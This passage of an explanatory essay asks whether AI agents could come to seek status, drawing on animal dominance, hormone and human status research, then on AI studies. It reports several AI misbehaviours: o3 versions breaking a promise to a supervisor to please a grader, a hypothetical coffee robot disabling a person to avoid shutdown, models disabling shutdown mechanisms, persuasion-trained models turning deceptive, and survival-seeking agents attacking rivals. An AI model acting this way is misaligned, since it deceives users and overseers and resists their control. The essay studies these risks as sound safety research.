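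*Dominance* (Bernstein, 1981) defended the concept of dominance between two animals but not the concept of rank. If the dominant member of a pair benefits, selection can favour attributes that help an animal become dominant. It cannot favour a rank as such, because rank depends on who else is in the group and is not inherited genetically. Bernstein wrote that rankings "may reflect our own ability to count". If so, a monkey could want to beat a particular rival but could hardly want a particular rank, such as third.

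The journal printed Bernstein's article with replies from other researchers. Altmann (1981), in *Dominance relationships*, asked in the subtitle whether such relationships were "the Cheshire cat's grin", which in Lewis Carroll's story remains after the cat has vanished. Robert Hinde and Saroj Datta defended dominance as an intervening variable, a quantity that is not directly observed but simplifies an explanation. Suppose that size, allies and past wins each affect who eats first, who gives way and who receives grooming. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, but connecting them all through dominance takes only six. By the same standard, a desire for rank is worth assuming if it explains several kinds of behaviour that would otherwise each need their own explanation.

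### Interest in rank when no food is at stake

Baboons apparently keep track of rank. In 2003 Thore Bergman and colleagues reported an experiment with wild females in Botswana. They played one female's threat grunts with another's screams from a hidden loudspeaker to simulate a quarrel. Listeners looked towards the loudspeaker longer when a female seemed to be threatening a higher-ranking member of another family than when the two females were relatives. A rank reversal between families could change the ranks of many animals, so the listeners seem to have known both who outranked whom and who belonged to which family.

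Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt found in 2005 that thirsty male rhesus macaques gave up some juice to look at the faces of high-ranking males, but looked at low-ranking males only in return for extra juice. This shows that the macaques were interested in other animals' rank, but not that they wanted high rank themselves. They may have looked because high-ranking males can be dangerous and are therefore useful to watch.

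Male chimpanzees come closer to showing a desire for rank itself. They challenge one another with no food or fertile female in sight, and they react strongly when their rank is threatened. The Leakey Foundation's *The Last Taboo* quotes Frans de Waal's account of the tantrums that Yeroen, a male at Arnhem, threw when he was in danger of losing the top position. Keepers fed the Arnhem chimpanzees, so hunger is an unlikely explanation, but top males had better access to females. The primatologist Joan Silk argued in 2002 that even seemingly random attacks can benefit the attacker by intimidating rivals. A challenge with no visible prize therefore does not prove that the animal wants rank for itself.

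Male mice can find attacking a weaker rival rewarding in itself. In 2016, Sam Golden and colleagues let male mice meet a weaker intruder in one chamber of a cage and no intruder in another. Aggressive males later preferred the chamber where they had met the intruder, although they had won no food or mate there, while unaggressive males avoided it. A mouse that enjoys such attacks might end up with high rank without wanting it.

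### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists explain why an animal competes in two ways. The ultimate cause is why natural selection favoured the behaviour, and the proximate cause is what produces it in a living animal, such as its hormones, what it has learned or what it wants. Buss and Durkee (2020) give an ultimate cause for status-striving in people. They argue that high rank has been associated with mates, allies, food and influence across history and cultures, so selection would have favoured mechanisms for pursuing it.

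The reproductive benefits of high rank don't establish what motivates an animal to seek it. A stag might fight because he wants the females nearby, because winning feels good, or because he wants to outrank his rival, and any of these motives could lead to more offspring. A desire for rank that evolved because it aided reproduction also need not be instrumental for the animal. Animals mate without wanting descendants, and a chimpanzee could likewise want high rank for its own sake.

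### What testosterone shows

Testosterone is the best-known candidate for a proximate cause. John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis for birds in 1990. Under this hypothesis, a male's testosterone rises to a breeding level in spring, rises further when rivals challenge him, and falls while he cares for his young. A dominant male's high testosterone may therefore be a result of his contests. In 2004 Martin Muller and Richard Wrangham reported that high-ranking male chimpanzees in Uganda had more testosterone, but also that levels rose when males were competing over fertile females, so the hormone may have more to do with mating than with rank.

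Researchers can test cause and effect more directly by giving animals testosterone. According to Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies*, doses of male hormone raised the rank of female chaffinches and Japanese quail but not of female starlings. In a 1970s experiment on captive talapoin monkeys, treated males became more aggressive towards the males below them but did not rise in rank. Extra aggression does little to raise an animal's rank if the animal directs it only at those that already yield.

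Researchers have looked for a winner effect in human testosterone levels. Early studies of tennis and chess players found higher levels in winners than in losers. Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined the available studies in 2017 and found that winners' levels rose more on average. The difference was much clearer in sport than in laboratory contests, where it was close to zero. Athletes care more about the result, which could explain the gap. But winners and losers in sport may also differ in effort and fitness, whereas an experimenter can decide a laboratory contest at random.

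Studies that give people testosterone have also had mixed results. Gideon Nave and colleagues reported in 2018 that, among 243 men, a single dose increased preference for high-status brands. But a trial of 1,000 men, published by Anna Dreber and colleagues in 2025, found no effect on risk-taking, generosity or willingness to compete. The trial did not measure preference for status goods, so it does not directly contradict the earlier result, but it gives reason to doubt that a single dose broadly affects ambition. At most, this research shows that men's bodies prepare for and respond to contests, which can be over many things besides rank.

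### Whether people want status for its own sake

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed studies from psychology, economics and other fields and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is closer to prestige than to dominance. They left out studies of dominance, so their conclusion does not imply that people want to dominate others. They also noted that few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to gain influence through fear.

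"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" sets four tests for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being, it must drive many kinds of behaviour, it must not derive from another motive, and it must appear across cultures and personalities. There is considerable evidence that the desire for status passes the first test. People with higher status reported greater well-being across several kinds of groups, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. When business students graduated and started work, their well-being rose if their status rose and fell if it fell. In a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of other needs did.

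The review is less convincing on the third test, which bears on whether people want status for itself. Anderson and colleagues concentrated on one rival explanation, that people seek status in order to belong. Status still predicted well-being after researchers accounted for how accepted people felt. But that finding does not rule out that people seek status for influence, privileges or access to scarce resources. The review lists these among the rewards of high status and argues that they are likely to make people pursue it.

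Benefiting from status also differs from wanting it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their status as high had better psychological health, but that aspiring to high status brought no such benefit.

A stronger test is whether people will give up something for status that brings nothing else. Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler reported such an experiment in 2004. Players in five societies could compete for a label and a round of applause before a stage in which they could win money, and they gave up some of their expected earnings to do so. This suggests that people value recognition beyond any benefit it brings them in the experiment. But the players may have been following a lifelong habit of pursuing recognition, formed because it usually brings other benefits.

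### How a useful means can become an end

Natural selection can turn a means into something that animals want for itself if four conditions hold:

1. Over many generations, individuals of higher rank leave more surviving offspring.
2. Individuals often cannot foresee when rank will pay, so those that pursue it only for a visible benefit miss much of the gain.
3. Individuals differ in how strongly rank itself motivates them, and their offspring partly inherit the difference.
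4. On average, the benefits of pursuing rank outweigh the effort and injuries.

If all four conditions hold, animals that want rank for itself will leave more descendants, and those descendants will pursue rank even where it brings nothing. Shivani and colleagues found that the first condition holds on average for female mammals. Chimpanzees have a heritable personality trait called Dominance, which fits the third condition, although it covers much more than a desire for rank. The fourth fails for the adult female chimpanzees at Gombe, whose challenges never changed the rank order for long.

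Wanting rank for itself can serve an animal better than wanting it for what it brings, but only if the benefits are hard to foresee and come often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal loses 1 unit each time it competes for rank, always wins, and later gains 5 units from its rank in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. An animal that wants rank for itself, and so always competes, gains 1 unit per opportunity on average (0.4 × 5 − 1). An animal that competes only when it foresees the benefit, and foresees it in a quarter of the cases where it will come, gains 0.4 (0.1 × 4), so wanting rank for itself is better. But an animal with perfect foresight would gain 1.6 (0.4 × 4) by competing only when rank will bring the benefit. And if rank brought the benefit in just 20% of cases, the animal that always competed would gain nothing on average.

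Learning can have a similar effect within one lifetime. In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to work for tokens they could exchange for food. The chimpanzees preferred these to tokens that bought nothing, so the value they had learned to place on a token still depended on what it could buy.

Reinforcement learning might do the same to an AI agent. The analogy holds best for the first condition, if training repeatedly pairs rank with reward. Attempts take the place of generations, and the network's weights carry a tendency forward as genes do. Many training methods also use a second network to estimate how much reward each situation will lead to, so becoming coordinator can count as progress before any reward arrives. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, the agent may keep seeking the position after it is no longer useful.

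But language models often have better foresight than animals. They can frequently work out from a task what the grader (the process that scores their answers) is likely to reward, so training might favour a model that wants reward and seeks rank only when rank leads to it. Other motives could succeed equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. Training cannot choose among motives that lead to the same actions and the same score. (Whether most goals make rank useful as a means, an idea related to instrumental convergence, is a separate question.)

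The analogy fails in other ways. An AI agent does not reproduce, so its rank cannot affect how many descendants it has, as a stag's rank does. Rank leads to reward only if the task and the scoring make it do so, and designers can change both. They can reward the whole team or penalise agents that take control unnecessarily. These changes help only if designers notice the problem, and retraining might merely teach an agent to recognise when seeking rank goes unrewarded.

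### What models report and what they do

A questionnaire is the easiest way to find out what a model values. In 2024, Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave four chatbots a standard survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. In that theory, power means control over people and resources, and achievement means success by social standards. The chatbots put less weight on power and achievement than people from 49 countries did, and more on independent thought and concern for everyone's welfare.

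Human writing is full of ambition, so a model that averaged it would probably not rate power below the human norm. Post-training towards helpful and harmless answers is a likely reason for the low ratings. But the ratings may reveal little about behaviour. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found in the same year that models gave more flattering answers to personality questions when they could tell they were being tested. In 2025 Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra compared the values models stated with the actions they chose in described situations, and found frequent mismatches.

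Behaviour is better evidence, but the same behaviour often fits several motives. The rarity of leaders in Wang and colleagues' teams is consistent with the low ratings for power, but also with agents that were ambitious and saw no advantage in leading. To tell motives apart, an experimenter has to change what the agent believes it will gain.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue its grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want. The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what those people want, so the researchers taught models that the grader disagreed with them.

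Two copies of a model trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so a model could not just imitate behavior it had read about. Naming two opposed parties mattered because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference often attributed it to the others.

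The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
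|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had learned from any documents, so believing that the grader wanted completion made little difference. Believing that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, four versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests a model that another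 group's training had taught to cheat on programming tests. In one choice of coding style, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks is rewarded, although the trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. They are not evidence of status-seeking. Human rank seems to have mattered little, since the late version leaned towards an automated grader over the company's leadership and showed little preference between leadership and users. The method also does not show whether a model that wants approval wants it for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later.

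### Adapting the experiment to status

Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could measure other dispositions. To apply it to status, an experimenter could change what a model believes a position brings. Suppose two copies of an agent each join a team that needs a coordinator. One copy has learned from documents that coordinators get extra computing time, while the other has learned that only ordinary members get it. The experimenter counts how often each copy tries to become coordinator.

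| What the agent wants | If coordinators get the computing time | If ordinary members get it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Tries for the post | Avoids the post |
| The post itself | Tries for the post | Tries for the post |
| Neither | Rarely tries | Rarely tries |

An agent might also try for the post in both cases because it expects the grader to reward initiative, or because it thinks the team needs a coordinator. The experimenter could test the first possibility with documents in which graders and users disagree about whether agents should take the post, and the second by giving the coordinator nothing useful to do. Requiring the agent to give up one of its chances to submit an answer in exchange for the post would show how strongly it wants the post.

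Habit is harder to rule out as the reason an agent takes charge. A model that has read about many capable leaders may announce a plan and start directing others without wanting anything from doing so. An experimenter could test for this by changing how agents get the leadership post, for example by giving it to whichever agent issues the fewest instructions. An agent that wants the post should then hold back, while one acting from habit should keep giving orders.

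The adapted test has a weakness that the original lacks. Højmark and colleagues looked for a difference between the two copies, but an agent that wants rank for itself would behave the same way in both. So would an agent that had not absorbed the documents or did not recall them during the task, which happened in some of the researchers' own tests. The experimenter would therefore have to show that the same documents change another choice, such as which team member the agent asks for spare computing time. The experimenter could then repeat the test on versions saved during a training run that rewarded coordinators. If early versions avoided the post when it brought nothing and later versions sought it anyway, training would have led the agent to want rank for itself rather than only for what it brings.

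## Whether goals in general lead AI agents to seek status

An agent that does not care about rank may still pursue it as a means to something else. Many AI researchers believe that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its options open, an idea they call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made it part of the case that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If almost any goal also gives an agent reason to seek status, agents might compete for it whatever their developers had trained them to do.

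### Zador and LeCun's argument

The best-known case against this worry rests on animals. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made it in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means but not the goal.
2. The drive to dominate others comes from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals become dominant and so to reproduce, which is why people assume that intelligence and dominance go together.
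3. AI systems did not go through natural selection. They therefore have no such drive, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun concluded that an accidental AI takeover is very unlikely, but they expected AI to bring new weapons, lost jobs and greater inequality.

Zador and LeCun's opponents accept that intelligence does not supply goals, and the animal evidence fits this, since hens and paper wasps form hierarchies without being especially clever. Zador and LeCun also point to female Asian elephants and orangutans, which are clever but have no clear hierarchies, and suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Experiments on testosterone give that suggestion only mixed support. The elephants and orangutans may also compete little because they would gain little by it, so these examples may not carry over to an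 AI agent that could gain a lot by competing.

The step from "did not evolve" to "has no such drive" is the weakest. Evolution can produce a drive to dominate, but other processes may also be able to. Rachum and colleagues' six networks had no evolutionary history, and training for reward was enough to give them ranks. Those networks may have had habits rather than drives, but a habit of taking what others want would still worry the people who work with such an agent.

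The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had made a similar argument in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines because of the problems our own ancestors faced. He thought AI systems were safe because their motivations were trivial, had no connection to a broad picture of the world and could lead to only a few kinds of action. He also thought it would be insane to give them real motivations and the power to act. LLM agents now have a broad picture of the world and can write code, send messages and spend money, so two of his three reasons for thinking AI safe no longer hold, even if the agents' motivations are still trivial.

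### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers argued with him and Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In reply, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described an imaginary robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

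Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot earns 0.99 points on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. Pressing the button earns more on average whenever there is any chance of being switched off.

Zador questioned whether the example resembles any real situation, since people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them, or build other robots to stop it. If pressing the button brought a 5% chance of failure for these reasons, pressing it would earn 0.95 and the robot should leave the button alone. A robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have gentler ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

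LeCun answered mostly with points about design. He argued that the robot would have no interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He also said that nobody competent would build a very powerful machine without putting safeguards into its objective, or without a way to add more when problems appeared. If the safeguards failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would defeat it. He compared Russell's worry to predicting that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

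Russell's counterexample was Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, since the company had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought the central disagreement was whether people can handle the gap between the objective they give a machine and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not.

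LeCun's answers assume that designers write an objective and can edit it. Developers of LLM agents now shape behavior through training instead, and find out afterwards what the model has learned. The models that disabled shutdown mechanisms to protect other models did so against their developers' wishes. The problem may still be solvable, but this shows that the safeguards are harder to install than brakes.

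LeCun has kept to the main argument while saying more about design. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed agents that plan their actions to minimise a set of costs, some of which designers would fix permanently. In 2023 he wrote on social media that humans would remain the "apex species" because AI would resemble a brilliant member of staff who has no wish to replace the boss. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because staff may hold back either from lack of ambition or because they would lose their jobs if they tried and failed. Low-ranking female chimpanzees at Gombe rarely gain by challenging their superiors, so we can infer little from their restraint about what they would do if challenges began to work.

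In the 2019 exchange, LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would also try to dominate. But an animal has an instrumental reason to seek dominance only when it would benefit, and female orangutans have little to gain because they seldom meet. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that instrumental motives are weak.

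### What Turner and colleagues proved

At the time of the debate, Alexander Turner was trying to state instrumental convergence mathematically. He published the result in 2021 with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, models that list the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each and where each action leads. A goal assigns a reward to every situation, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible.

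A small decision tree contains the main idea:

| First move | Outcomes the agent can still choose |
|---|---|
| Left | A |
| Right | B, C or D |

Suppose a goal gives the four outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The best outcome is A in 6 of the 24 possible orders and B, C or D in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of these goals. Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent can do on average across many goals. Going left is worth 2.5 on average. Going right is worth 3.75, because the agent can pick the best of B, C and D, which is worth 4 in three-quarters of the orders and 3 in the rest.

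The general theorem holds even if goals are not drawn at random. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the outcomes on the left can be relabelled so that they fit inside the set of outcomes on the right. Then if one takes any goal and shuffles which outcome receives which value, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour going right as favour going left. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with one outcome and staying on leaves it with many, so staying on is optimal for most goals in this sense.

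"Most" here refers to a count of possible goals, not the probability that a real agent will have one of them, because developers do not choose goals at random. If they reward A, the optimal agent goes left. The count also depends on how finely goals distinguish between outcomes. An agent that cares only whether coffee arrives may be indifferent among B, C and D, in which case the extra options on the right have no value to it.

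The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may not be optimal, for instance because the agent never tried going right. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies hold for many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing their goals readily redirects them to different outcomes. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question, and Turner has since warned against using the 2021 theorem to predict what training will produce.

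Turner also criticized the 2019 debate. In his view, the participants were arguing past each other because none of them asked a well-defined question. He thought they should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's likely goal, and then asked how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that the agent would learn to do it. He credited Zador and LeCun with one good point, which was that people choose the objective, so someone has to explain why that objective would reward seeking power.

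Philosophers have argued against inferring danger from the mathematical results. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. A bias towards an action can also be too small to make that action likely. If an agent has a thousand possible actions, for example, doubling the probability of one could still leave it very unlikely. Gallow's third bias could lead an agent to seek status, but only where status gives the agent more options.

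### Applying the argument to status

Status helps an agent only if other agents or people can grant or withhold something useful, and do so according to status. Computing time helps with almost any task, because whoever controls a computer can use it whatever their status.

Suppose six agents share 60 hours of computing time a day, normally 10 each. Each agent has its own research problem and its own score. One is designing a battery, another is translating an archive, and a third is trying to prove a theorem. One of the six can become coordinator, whose only power is to divide the hours. The coordinator can leave the division as it is, so whoever holds the post can do everything an ordinary member can, and more. This meets the condition in Turner and colleagues' theorem, so agents with very different goals all have a reason to want the post.

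An agent that wants the post may still have no reason to compete for it. Suppose the coordinator takes 20 hours and leaves 8 for each of the others, and campaigning uses 3 hours of each contender's time. Winning is worth 12 hours more than losing. With three equal contenders, each has a one-in-three chance, worth 4 hours, and comes out 1 hour ahead on average. A fourth contender would lower the expected gain to 3 hours, which campaigning would use up. The other agents should therefore yield, as the doves do in the Hawk–Dove game, even though they would like the post just as much. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this competition because it applies to one agent at a time and treats all others as part of the environment.

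Suppose the same agents have the same problems, but each one's allocation is fixed at 10 hours and no member can change it. The battery designer tests ideas in a simulator, and the mathematician submits proofs to a program that checks them. Both programs give the same result whoever submits the work. Higher status wouldn't get an agent any more computing time, and an agent that spent 3 hours campaigning to be called coordinator would have only 7 left. All six agents would still like more computing time, so instrumental convergence holds for computing time but not for status.

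Many real posts fall between these cases because they have duties. A coordinator who has to spend half its time answering questions can no longer do everything an ordinary member can, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent has to weigh the post's benefits against its duties, and the result will depend on the agent's goals.

Russell's argument about survival can even favour deference. An agent that can keep working only while people approve of it has reason to avoid challenging them, much like Reddon's subordinate cichlids. The same agent might seek status by working reliably until people trusted it with more, but it would then be seeking prestige rather than dominance. That is harmless if the agent keeps working reliably once it has their trust.

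Status can also become useful to an agent because of what other agents have learned. If its teammates defer to titles, as Barkett's models did, a title gives the agent influence over them. It then has a practical reason to want one, even without human-like ambition. In that case, the text account would explain why the teammates defer, and the incentive account would explain why the agent seeks the title.

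### Breeding AI systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI evolves, contrary to what Zador and LeCun had assumed. He argued that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems differ from one another, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new versions inherit much from old ones. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and countries to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems, since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

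In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing. Selection makes creatures selfish when nobody is choosing which ones reproduce. So far, people choose which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. Companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild.

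Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Boudry and Friederich consider several ways AI might differ. It has many more uses than a reactor or an aeroplane, so regulators may not foresee every failure. Even its makers struggle to understand how it works, though farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. A clever system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from.

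That last reply is sound but incomplete. Selfishness could come from somewhere else, such as human text or a badly designed reward, and hiding it would then protect it. The larger problem is that breeders get only the traits they select for. The pecking order was discovered in domestic hens, whose reproduction people had controlled for thousands of years, and breeding them for eggs had not removed their ranks.

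Poultry breeding also shows that breeders can accidentally select for harmful competition. A hen may lay well partly by harming her cage-mates, so breeding from the best individual layers can spread that behaviour. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he kept each family of hens in one cage and bred from the families that did best as groups. The hens' beaks were untrimmed, so they could injure each other badly. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, and the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Developers who train several agents together also choose between selecting individuals and selecting groups. If they keep the agents with the highest individual scores, they may be keeping the ones that took most from their teammates.

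Some buyers could select AI agents for dominance as deliberately as others select for docility. Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because people have bred some dogs to fight. Similarly, a company choosing an agent to negotiate with other companies' agents may prefer the one that makes its opponents back down.

Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for feral AI systems, which copy themselves and compete for computing time and money without human control. They expect that after many generations such systems would strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, whether the systems sought rank would depend partly on ecological conditions. A program that could copy itself to another computer more easily than it could fight for its current one would have less reason to seek rank, like an elephant that can walk away from a contest.

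### Competing for audiences and for food

Whether people's choices keep AI systems tame depends on what those choices reward. Batu El and James Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small open models, a Qwen and a Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model simulated the customers, voters and readers and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions.

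The trained models became more persuasive and less honest, although they were instructed to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This is a problem for the comparison with airlines, because passengers notice crashes, but the simulated readers apparently did not notice, or did not mind, much of the deception.

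The experiment measured how well the models won approval, and it has little to do with status. The models had no standing that lasted from one contest to the next, and no rival learned to yield to them. Any votes a campaign statement won went to the candidate it was written for. A follow-up experiment could study status by letting winners keep a reputation that later audiences could see, then testing whether a model would give up a sale to protect it.

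Experiments with scarce resources come closer to the conditions in which animals form ranks. In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put LLM agents into a simulated world to see whether they would try to survive without being told to. The agents used energy as they moved, and they died when it ran out. They could gather more, share it, reproduce or attack one another. When energy was plentiful, they often shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates in the strongest models passed 80%. In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%.

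These agents behaved as though survival mattered to them, as Russell would predict, but they may also have been repeating what characters do in survival games and stories. Killing a rival does not create a dominance relationship, because a dominant animal needs a living subordinate that yields the next time they meet. To find out whether scarcity leads LLM agents to form ranks, an experimenter would have to let them threaten one another without killing, let them recognise one another, and record which agents give way over many meetings.

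Scramble competition, in which no agent can keep the others away from a scarce resource, should produce no ranks. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) measured agents' restraint by having groups of five share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the original 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, they could fish forever. Most models took too much and emptied the lake, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. No agent could stop the others from fishing, so an agent with high rank would have had no way to use it.

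### What varied training favours

All these experiments put an agent into one kind of contest, but developers train their models on many different tasks. Researchers have begun to use the mathematics of evolution to work out which traits will spread during such training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists devised to track how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose an agent gives orders to its teammates in 20 of 100 attempts. Those attempts score 0.6 on average and the other 80 score 0.5, so the overall average is 0.52. The covariance is 0.016, which divided by 0.52 is about 0.031. If training favours attempts in proportion to their scores, the share of attempts in which the agent gives orders will rise by that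 amount in the next round, from 20% to about 23%.

The equation requires only that giving orders correlates with success, so the trait can spread even if the orders achieve nothing. An agent might, for example, give orders when it has already worked out a good plan, and the plan earns the score. Giving orders would then spread as a useless gene can spread by lying next to a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. An agent could therefore come to behave like a leader even if leading never helped it.

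The equation also has a second term, for changes in the trait itself between rounds. To remove it, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems while altering only the layers after the one they were measuring. Training could change which answers the model gave, but not how the measured layer represented a given answer. They followed 15 internal features over 20 rounds, and the Price equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. This supports the method, but the reward depended only on correct answers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about how agents treat one another.

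*Physics of RL* describes a mathematical model of training in which the variety of tasks affects what the agent learns. In each attempt the agent either reasons about how to earn reward or relies on a skill specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, and improvements carry over to similar tasks. A specific skill can easily win if there is only one task, but reasoning about reward gains an advantage when there are many, because practice in one helps in the others. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. This result depends on the favourable assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do.

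Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They broke down changes in how common a trait is into the contributions of separate training pressures, and checked the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

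*Physics of RL* mentions that this reasoning could also apply to instrumental power-seeking. It applies to status-seeking only if status matters in enough training tasks. Seeking reward helps an agent in every task, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, but seeking status helps only in tasks where somebody responds to it. For example, if seeking status gains an agent 3 points in those tasks and loses it 1 point in all the others, a general habit of seeking status will raise its average score only if those tasks make up more than a quarter of the total. Otherwise, more varied training should weaken the habit, or teach the agent to check who controls what it needs before seeking status.

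The evidence that training produces even reward-seeking is so far inconsistent. Højmark and colleagues found it growing in OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. There is even less reason to expect an agent to develop a general habit of seeking status from tasks it does alone, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing code. No teammate in such a task can defer to the agent or give it anything, and the agent usually earns the reward by following the user's instructions.

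## What language models learn about rank from human text

Training an agent on tasks it does alone gives it little reason to seek status. But developers start this training with a model that has already learned to predict many conversations between people of unequal rank, and predicting them well requires learning who usually defers.

Suppose many training texts show surgeons and trainees disagreeing, and the trainee gives way in the next line 80% of the time and the surgeon 20% (these numbers are invented). Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that followed. A model that puts the chance of giving way at 50% for both has an average penalty of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for a model that puts it at 80% for trainees and 20% for surgeons. Training therefore favours the model that treats them differently, even without anyone labelling surgeons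 as higher in rank.

The training texts contain both sides of each disagreement, so whether the model stands firm or yields should depend on which speaker's part it is writing. Most experiments on rank in language models have tested a version of this prediction by using the prompt to change the rank of an agent or its partner.

### From Air Force ranks to film reviews

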